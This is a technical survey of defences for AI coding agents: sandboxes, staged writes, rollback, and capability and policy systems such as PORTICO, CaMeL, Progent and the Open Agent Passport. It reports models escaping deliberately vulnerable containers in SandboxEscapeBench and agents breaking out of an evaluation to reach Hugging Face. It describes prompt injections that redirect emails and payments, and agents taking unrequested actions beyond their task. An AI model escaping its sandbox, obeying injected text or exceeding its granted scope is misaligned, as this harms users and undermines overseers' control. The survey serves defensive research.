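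Connections to services on the developer's machine raise the same problem. A Mac user can allow them so that tests can reach a local database, but the setting opens every port on the machine, including the port of any debugger that accepts commands without a password. The general remedy is to give the sandbox access only to the service that a task needs. *Tracekit Box* does this by giving each microVM only the channels to the host that the operator has chosen.

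A folder attached with write access can be as dangerous as the project files that Cursor acted on outside its sandbox, and for the same reason. Anthropic therefore advises against granting write access to folders that hold programs or shell startup files.

### A flaw in the shared kernel or runtime

A sandbox with the right policy can still fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. A well-known example is CVE-2024-21626 in runc, which Docker and many other container systems use. According to Rashidi's summary, runc accidentally left open a file descriptor for a folder on the host, and a specially prepared container could use it to reach the host's files.

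The container's namespaces did not help because they control which names a process can look up, and a process can use a descriptor it already holds without a lookup. A container runtime can prevent this class of flaw by closing every descriptor the container doesn't need before any of the container's code runs, and by confirming that the working directory is inside the container. runc's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but the fix protects agents that run in containers only on hosts that have installed the update.

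### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether language models can exploit weaknesses of this kind. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios, each containing a known weakness that the researchers deliberately included. Eight scenarios concern the container runtime and its configuration, six concern the kernel, and four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers.

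A model receives a shell inside a container and instructions to escape. It succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from the host's file system. The host is a virtual machine, so a successful model is still confined. Each model attempted every scenario five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
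| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

The averages combine very different results on easy and hard scenarios. The best models did well on scenarios that an expert would solve in under half an hour, most of which involved configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts on scenarios of medium difficulty, and neither ever succeeded on the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

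These results were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested four newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. By the same measure, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 56%, which would be ten of the 18 scenarios. The higher token limit probably accounts for some of the improvement.

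In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the model's own actions. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the agent's access and attract attention. If each model made all 90 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds.

The benchmark shows that the strongest models can now escape a container with a known weakness. It did not measure how often real containers have such a weakness, and nobody was monitoring the models or trying to stop them. It also did not test whether models could break out of virtual machines or discover new flaws.

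Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which regards a virtual machine as the minimum and advises adding a container inside it. Their recommendation goes somewhat further than their data, because they did not compare a fully updated, carefully configured container with a microVM in any scenario. But an operator who relies on containers has to avoid every configuration mistake and install every kernel update promptly. A virtual machine still offers protection after some of those mistakes, because a process that compromises the inner kernel also has to get past the virtualisation software.

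### Network services that reach further

Most agents need some network access, if only to download libraries. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs a command in a network namespace with no direct outside connection. Traffic can leave only through a proxy that checks host names, so programs that don't use the proxy can't connect.

Data sent to an allowed domain can still reach an attacker. GitHub, for example, hosts both the developer's repositories and those of any attacker who opens an account. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data out. Cursor describes the network as blocked by default, but its standard setting adds a built-in list of allowed domains, which includes GitHub and everything under Google's API domain. *Sandlock* argues for finer rules based on the type of web request and the path on the server. Such rules could allow downloads from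 one repository and refuse uploads, although a download request can still carry some data in its URL.

The proxy also relies on the host name that the program supplies, because it normally can't read encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach a host not on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

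Codex has a documented limitation that resembles a file race. Before allowing a host name, it looks up the network address and blocks the request if the address belongs to a private network. However, the name can start pointing to a different address before the connection is made. OpenAI says that the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and that a complete fix would have to ensure that the connection uses the address that was checked. Where an attacker may control the lookups, OpenAI recommends enforcing the restriction at a lower level of the network.

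Even a correct check covers only the first connection. If an allowed service fetches pages, builds software or forwards messages for its users, it makes its own connections under its own network rules. An operator therefore has to consider what each allowed service can do for the agent, and restrict the service as well as the agent.

In July 2026, the isolation around an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation failed, and agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then contained the agents and later paused part of its training.

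### Holding changes until someone accepts them

A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project doesn't stop it from ruining that project. In the reports Zhong and colleagues reviewed, 58% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack stayed within the project folder, where a typical sandbox permits writing. Staged writes address this by keeping the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them.

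Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that works this way. One of their examples is a project with a malicious library. When the agent compiles the project, the library reads the developer's SSH key and changes the startup file of the developer's shell. With YoloFS, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. YoloFS stores the changed startup file in a staging area, and the original stays as it was.
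2. It takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command affected.
3. If the agent notices the unexpected change, it can return to the state before the command and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

YoloFS can also prompt the user before a process opens a sensitive file. The user doesn't have to write a complete policy beforehand and can adjust the rules while the agent works.

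The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they appeared to serve the task, but the changes remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

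Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate: with eight successes, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. The more dependable protection is that the original files survive until the user decides whether to accept the changes. This still depends on careful review, and a tired developer may accept a bad change that looks reasonable. But reviewing changes once at the end of a task takes less attention than answering dozens of prompts during it.

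Staging could also help with the hook flaws in Cursor. While a new settings file is only staged, an editor that reads the original folder has no hook to run. The user is still at risk if they accept the file without understanding what it does.

### Returning to an earlier state

Restoring files may not be enough if a program is still running. A development server, for example, may keep using file contents it loaded into memory before the restoration. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that saves and restores files and memory together. The sandbox stores only what has changed since the previous checkpoint, which reduces the time for a checkpoint or rollback to a few milliseconds, according to Rashidi. Its main purpose is to let a model try several approaches from the same starting point, but its speed would also make it practical to save a checkpoint before every command.

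*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* points out that ordinary containers have no simple way to return a running session to an earlier state. It proposes treating each of an agent's actions as a transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace. For instance, if a Python library fails halfway through installation, the sandbox restores the environment to its earlier state. Rashidi reports that in the paper's own evaluation, the system intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back every failed action. The interception rate covers only commands that the evaluation classed as high-risk, so it doesn't show whether the system would catch harmful commands that look harmless.

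### What rollback cannot recall

Rollback works only on state that the sandbox controls. In the example of the malicious library, it can restore the shell's startup file, but it can't undo the theft if the library has already sent the SSH key to an attacker. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the cases in Zhong and colleagues' review. Rollback can't reverse any other action outside the sandbox either, and neither could Caper's snapshots. It can even make matters worse, because the agent may return to a point before it sent a payment and send it again.

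A sandbox can hold back some outgoing actions the way YoloFS holds back file changes. It could hold an email or an upload until the user accepts the result. This does not work when the agent needs a response to continue, as when it downloads a library or queries a server. Those requests have to leave during the task, and each may carry data out. What the agent may read and where it may connect therefore have to be decided before the command runs. If a key leaks, the developer has to revoke it and issue a new one.

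## Capability designs for agent tools

A sandbox gives every command inside it the same access, whether the command compiles a whole project or prints one file. Capability designs grant access per request, so a tool can use only the resources it is given for that request. The usual argument for them starts with the example of a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

### The confused deputy

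Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a FORTRAN compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

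The operating system let the compiler write its output to the billing file, as the customer had asked, because the compiler had permission to write there. The compiler held authority from the operators and was acting for the customer, but it had no way to indicate whose authority a particular write should use. Hardy called a program a confused deputy when someone else leads it to use its broad authority on their behalf.

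A coding agent is in the same position because it runs with the developer's ambient authority and reads text written by strangers. A prompt injection can lead it to use that authority for them. The tools behind an agent can be deputies too. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that an agent using MCP reaches a database or file system through an MCP server, which uses its own credentials. A hijacked agent can therefore try to use the server the way Tymshare's customer used the compiler. Rashidi describes SEAgent, a system that addresses the same problem between agents, where one agent uses its own rights on another's behalf.

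### Access without names

Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities before Hardy's paper, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a file, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list and can't edit the list itself, so it can't forge a capability.

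The difference from ordinary permissions is easiest to see in the condition that each system checks. Suppose a process running as user u asks to perform action a on a file named n, while the file system is in state s. An ordinary system allows the request if

permitted(u, a, lookup(n, s)).

In a capability system, the process gives a position i in its list C. The entry there is C[i] = (o, R), where o is the object and R is the set of permitted actions. The system allows the request if

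a ∈ R.

The second condition doesn't depend on which user the process runs as, so running as a powerful user gives it no extra access. It also doesn't depend on the name or the state of the file system, so another process can't redirect the request by changing what a name refers to.

Tymshare could have used this to protect its billing file. The customer's own command interpreter would open the output file, using only the customer's rights, and pass the opened file to the compiler. If the customer named the billing file, the open would fail before the compiler started. The compiler would never receive a name, so it would not need a list of forbidden names, and there would be no race over the name because nothing would look it up again. Borisov and colleagues' remedy for setuid programs, in which an unprivileged process opens the file and passes back the descriptor, works on the same principle.

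### Capsicum and WASI

A Unix file descriptor already resembles a capability, but an ordinary process can also open other files by path. Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010 and is now part of FreeBSD, prevents this. A process first opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, which it can't leave. From then on, the kernel refuses any system call from that process or its descendants that uses a global name, such as an absolute path. The process can still use its descriptors, each of which can carry limited rights, such as reading but not writing. If it has a descriptor for a folder, it can also open files beneath that folder.

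Existing programs often need changes to work this way. When Watson's team confined tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, its hostname lookups stopped working because the library it used for them needed to open configuration files by path. A developer has to find such dependencies and either open the files beforehand or move the work to a helper process.

WASI, which dates from 2019, applies similar rules to programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format that many programming languages can target. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls and can only call functions supplied by the runtime that executes it. WASI is a standard set of those functions. To open a file, the program must supply a descriptor for a folder that the user made available when starting it. The runtime still has the user's ambient authority, so the protection depends on it resolving paths correctly. Programs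 such as npm and Git would also need to be built for WASI before an agent could use them this way.

### One report under three designs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise one file, `reports/q3.txt`. Hidden text in the report instructs the agent to do as much damage as it can, and the model complies. The harness could use any of these designs:

- **Text filter.** The agent has a shell. A denylist refuses well-known destructive commands and any command that mentions a credential file, and everything else runs with the developer's authority.
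- **Isolated process.** The agent has a shell in a sandbox that can read and write the project folder and has no network access. This is stricter about reading than the defaults in Claude Code and Cursor.
- **Capability-based tool.** The developer selects the report, and the harness opens it for reading. The model has a single tool, which takes no path and returns text from that open file. The summary goes to the developer as plain text.

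| What the agent could still do | Text filter | Isolated process | Capability-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read other files | Any the developer can read, using a command the list omits | Any in the project | None |
| Change or delete files | Any the developer can change | Any in the project, including settings that other programs later act on | None |
| Send data over the network | Yes | Not directly | No |
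| Start other programs | Yes | Yes, inside the sandbox | No |
| Make the report's name refer to another file | Yes | Yes, inside the project | No |
| Give the developer a false summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the difference comes from how narrow each set of rules is. A filter that accepted only the exact command `cat reports/q3.txt` would prevent most of the harm listed in its column, although another process could still change what the name refers to. A sandbox could also expose only that file. But someone would have to write the filter or sandbox policy for this task and replace it for the next one. With the capability-based tool, the developer grants access by selecting the file and doesn't have to remember to write a separate rule.

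The narrow grant can also hinder legitimate work. If the developer then asks how the figures compare with the previous quarter, the agent can't look for the older report and has to request it. A sandbox is still useful with this design. If the report were a PDF, a flaw in the text-extraction software could let a malicious file take over the tool, and process isolation would limit the damage.

### Capabilities and policy checks in agent systems

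Five recent systems apply these ideas to AI agents, but only PORTICO gives the model something close to a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how PORTICO issues temporary handles to a coding agent, each for one resource and one kind of effect, such as writing to a particular file. The harness acts only on a handle that matches its own records, so the file's name alone is not enough to write to it.

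In the other four systems, the model requests an action, and the software checks the request or confines the tool that carries it out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares each tool call with rules written for the user's task. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each MCP server in a container that enforces a list of permissions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a signed list of permissions and limits.

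The word "capability" has a different meaning in most of these papers:

| System | What its designers call a capability | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | A temporary handle for a resource and an effect | Whether a valid handle covers the call |
| CaMeL | A label on a piece of data, recording its source and who may receive it | The labels on the tool call's arguments |
| Progent | None (it uses the word "privilege") | The tool's name and arguments |
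| AgentBound | A kind of access, such as reading files | What the server's container may reach |
| Open Agent Passport | A kind of action, such as charging a payment | The call's arguments and the limits in the passport |

A rule that allows `read_file` with the path `reports/q3.txt` approves only a name, which the tool must then resolve to a file. If the tool does so carelessly, a symbolic link or a race condition can direct it to a different file. Lilienthal and Hong observe that defences such as CaMeL and Progent assume that each tool call is atomic and that nothing changes between calls. PORTICO is also exposed, because its guarantees depend on the harness matching each call to the right resource.

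Policy checks can also express limits that a simple file capability can't. For example, a rule can allow messages only to Alice, or payments up to $500. A designer can combine the two approaches by checking a request against a policy and then giving the tool an opened file.

### Limiting what an injection can change

CaMeL separates planning from reading. Suppose the user asks an agent to summarise the report and email the summary to Alice. The system works as follows:

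1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: read the report, summarise it, send the result to Alice.
2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the report and returns a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with the sources it came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the recipient's address had come from the report instead of the user, for example, the policy could stop the email.

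Hidden text in the report can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of office tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The loss is larger than that average for some kinds of work. If a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a colleague's email, the first model can't write the program because it never receives the email. Coding often presents the same problem, since an agent may have to read an error message before it can choose which file to edit.

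Progent is more flexible about such tasks. In Shi and colleagues' main example, an agent has to follow a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the email-sending tool, so Progent blocks the call.

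The injection might also cause the model that writes the policy to add such a rule. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions covers another. If the new policy allows only what the old one did, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. About 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

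With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

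In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come from the quality of the rules GPT-4o wrote, not from the solver's approval step. In a separate comparison, refusing all expansions lowered the attack rate further, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Careful human review reduced the attack rate to zero. An ordinary user might not review expansions as carefully, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers approved.

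### The Passport's fall from 74.6% to 0%

The Open Agent Passport is a signed file that lists the kinds of action an agent may take and sets limits on them, such as a maximum payment. The harness pauses each tool call and compares it with the passport using fixed rules. It refuses the call if it breaks a rule or if the check is unavailable. The decision doesn't use a language model, and it took a median of 53 milliseconds on the vendor's servers.

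In a public contest, people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to transfer money. Uchibeke reports that they succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a restrictive one.

| | Easiest tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the passport allowed | To any recipient, with high limits | None |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Both tiers used the Passport, so the comparison does not show the effect of adding it to an unprotected agent. In the easiest tier, an attacker won by obtaining a transfer that the policy allowed. In the hardest, the software would have refused every payment, including one that the bank wanted to make. The fall from 74.6% to 0% confirms that the check refuses what its operator configured it to refuse, which is useful but much less than the size of the fall suggests.

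Participants also chose which tiers to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. The paper is inconsistent about the hardest tier. One passage describes a policy that allowed transfers to approved recipients, but the paper's account of the test and Uchibeke's later paper both make clear that no payments were allowed.

That later paper, Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026), reports a fairer test. It replays 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. In the three tiers that allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. With the check on, they did so in none of 69,297 runs. The check did not block all payments, since 25,370 runs still included a payment to an approved recipient.

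The 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Because attacks from the same session tend to be alike, Uchibeke gives a cautious upper bound of 0.38% per session for failures with the check on. In many of the failures, the attacker forged a message stating that the recipient had already passed verification. The forgery worked on seven of the models but could not affect the check, which compares the actual recipient with the list.

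Neither paper measures lost usefulness, because every request in both came from an attack. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software and ran the contest, so it would be valuable for an outside group to test the software with both attacks and legitimate payments.

### Who writes the policy

All five systems enforce a policy that someone has to write. Rashidi finds that the enforcement mechanisms in his survey assume an honest policy author and do not address mistakes in the policy. This criticism is slightly overstated for AgentBound, because Bühler and colleagues measured how accurately software can write the permissions.

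In AgentBound, each MCP server has a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, modelled on Android app permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows this access to particular folders or web addresses, and a Docker container enforces these limits. Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular servers from their code, then asked the developers of 96 of them to check the results. They report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections, and 74% of the developers never answered.

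The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand and compared them with the generated ones. They report 96.5% agreement, counting each of 17 possible permissions separately. Most servers need only a few of these, so agreement on the rest is easy. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one exactly for 28 of the 48 servers. Of the 29 differences, 23 were missing permissions, which would stop part of the server from working, and six were unnecessary permissions, which would weaken the protection. Users would probably notice a missing permission quickly, but nothing would alert them to an unnecessary one.

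Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task instead of relying on handwritten policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update to relax them. Progent's approval step for policy expansions can prevent this if the approver pays attention. It doesn't help if the first policy is too broad, for example because the user's request was vague.

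PORTICO relies on a written contract for each task that lists the files the agent may use from the start, those it may request later and those it may never touch. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether different authors would write similar ones. For a task that takes an agent ten minutes, writing the contract might take more work than the supervision it replaces, but an organisation that runs the same kind of task every day could reuse a template.

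### Grants that are too broad or last too long

A capability limits harm only if it is narrow. A handle that gives write access to the developer's whole home folder is a capability, but it would still let an agent delete everything in the folder. One of the developers who replied to Bühler and colleagues argued similarly that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses. AgentBound asks the user to name the variables when the server runs, but this adds another prompt.

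PORTICO tested narrow grants on 37 programming tasks that tended to need extra files, each run five times with Qwen3-Coder 30B. Agents with a fixed allowlist succeeded in 97% of runs. Agents limited to the files listed at the start of the contract succeeded in 21%, and allowing them to request further files raised this to 87%. Most of the drop therefore came from agents being unable to extend their initial grants.

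In a separate set of 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, agents broke the contract in 82% of runs with the allowlist, 86% with a simple sandbox and none with PORTICO. The contract used to score the runs also controlled PORTICO, whereas the sandbox was not given the contract's rules. The PORTICO result therefore mainly confirms that the software enforced those rules.

A right may also outlast its purpose. One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is an agent that adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and briefly needs to edit `src/serialization.py` as well:

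1. The agent requests access to the second file. The contract lists the file as available on request, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it.
2. The agent uses the handles to make the edit.
3. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handles.
4. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses the call.

The event that ends a grant must come from a trusted source, such as a test process that the monitor started. The model's own statement that it has finished has no effect on the grant.

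To isolate the effect of cancellation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed all ten tasks. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to read a file again after its grant had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. That difference follows almost directly from the design, but the test also shows that cancellation did not interfere with these tasks. In trials on real code repositories, however, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with cancellation and all 42 without it. Some contracts had ended access too early or provided no way to renew it.

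A capability is harder to cancel when programs pass it directly to one another. On Unix, for example, a program that has sent a descriptor to another process generally can't take it back. The classic remedy is to hand out a reference to an intermediary that the owner can switch off, and PORTICO's harness is such an intermediary. Cancellation is also subject to a race condition. If the grant ends after the harness approves a call but before the call takes effect, the call may still go through, so Santos-Grueiro requires the harness to check the handle again immediately before the effect when calls can overlap.

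Revoking a grant does not erase the information an agent has already obtained through it. For example, after PORTICO cancels access to a file, whatever the agent has read remains in the model's context, and the agent can repeat it in a later tool call.

### Shells and other ordinary programs

Most command-line programs rely on ambient authority. For example, npm opens its scripts, libraries and settings by path, and a harness could not easily pass it a descriptor for each one. An agent with an unrestricted shell can also use it to bypass the limits on its other tools, as in many of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues reviewed.

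The agent systems only partly handle shells. PORTICO tries to work out from a command's text which files and network addresses it will use, which brings back the difficulties of a command gate. It refuses any command it can't classify or asks for approval, and its guarantees don't cover arbitrary shell syntax. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, but then it can't protect tools built into the agent, which in coding agents usually include the shell.

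A practical approach is to apply capabilities at two scales. The harness can provide narrow tools for common actions, such as reading one file, and treat a whole test run as a single tool with its own sandbox. The sandbox would contain a private copy of the project and an output folder, and would have no network access. Programs inside it could still use ordinary paths, but those paths would lead only to these folders. AgentBound similarly runs unmodified MCP servers inside containers. It added less than a millisecond to each operation and up to about 0.4 seconds to a server's start. Bühler and colleagues did not measure whether agents completed fewer tasks with it.

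With this arrangement, a hostile test script could ruin its own copy of the project and report false results, but it could not reach the developer's keys.

### Harmful use of a right properly granted

Capabilities determine which actions are possible, but a permitted action can still be unwise or dishonest. Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 hostile or vulnerable MCP servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, including servers that contacted unapproved addresses or opened files outside their permissions. It did not stop five others, and it prevented only some of the several attacks combined in the last. One of the five was a server for telling the time, whose description contained instructions that led the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The time server never exceeded its permissions, and the payment server was allowed to make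 payments.

The Passport has the same limit. In *APort Vault*, all 25,370 runs that ended in an approved payment began with an attack, and Uchibeke did not try to judge which of those payments were legitimate. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one, as when an agent splits a large transfer into many small ones. The version Uchibeke describes checks each call separately, although a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

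An agent may misuse its rights without any attacker. Rashidi summarises a study of this behaviour that covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four agent products and six underlying models. The researchers gave agents harmless tasks and counted how often the agents took actions that nobody had requested. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Agents that act freely by default, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

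Rashidi thinks the result suggests that the agent responds to an explicit statement of scope and does not infer the limits from the task. The figures fit that reading, but they also show that stating the scope plainly worked very well in these scenarios. They don't measure how much damage the extra actions would do, and since the scenarios were harmless, the rate may not apply to hostile ones. In each case the agent already had permission for what it did, so a permission check would have allowed it.

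Rashidi also notes that none of the access-control papers in his survey addresses this problem. Narrower grants would address part of it. An agent that holds only a read handle for one report can't tidy up the folder around it. But for broader tasks, such as improving a program's tests, the useful edits and the unrequested ones may need exactly the same access. A model, such as auto mode's judge, or a person reviewing staged changes must then judge which edits the user intended.

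A harness could also enforce the scope stated in the sentence that guided Claude Code by turning it into a PORTICO contract or a first Progent policy. The agent would then have to stay within that scope even if the model stopped following the sentence. But if the user doesn't state a scope, whoever or whatever writes the policy has to guess it too.
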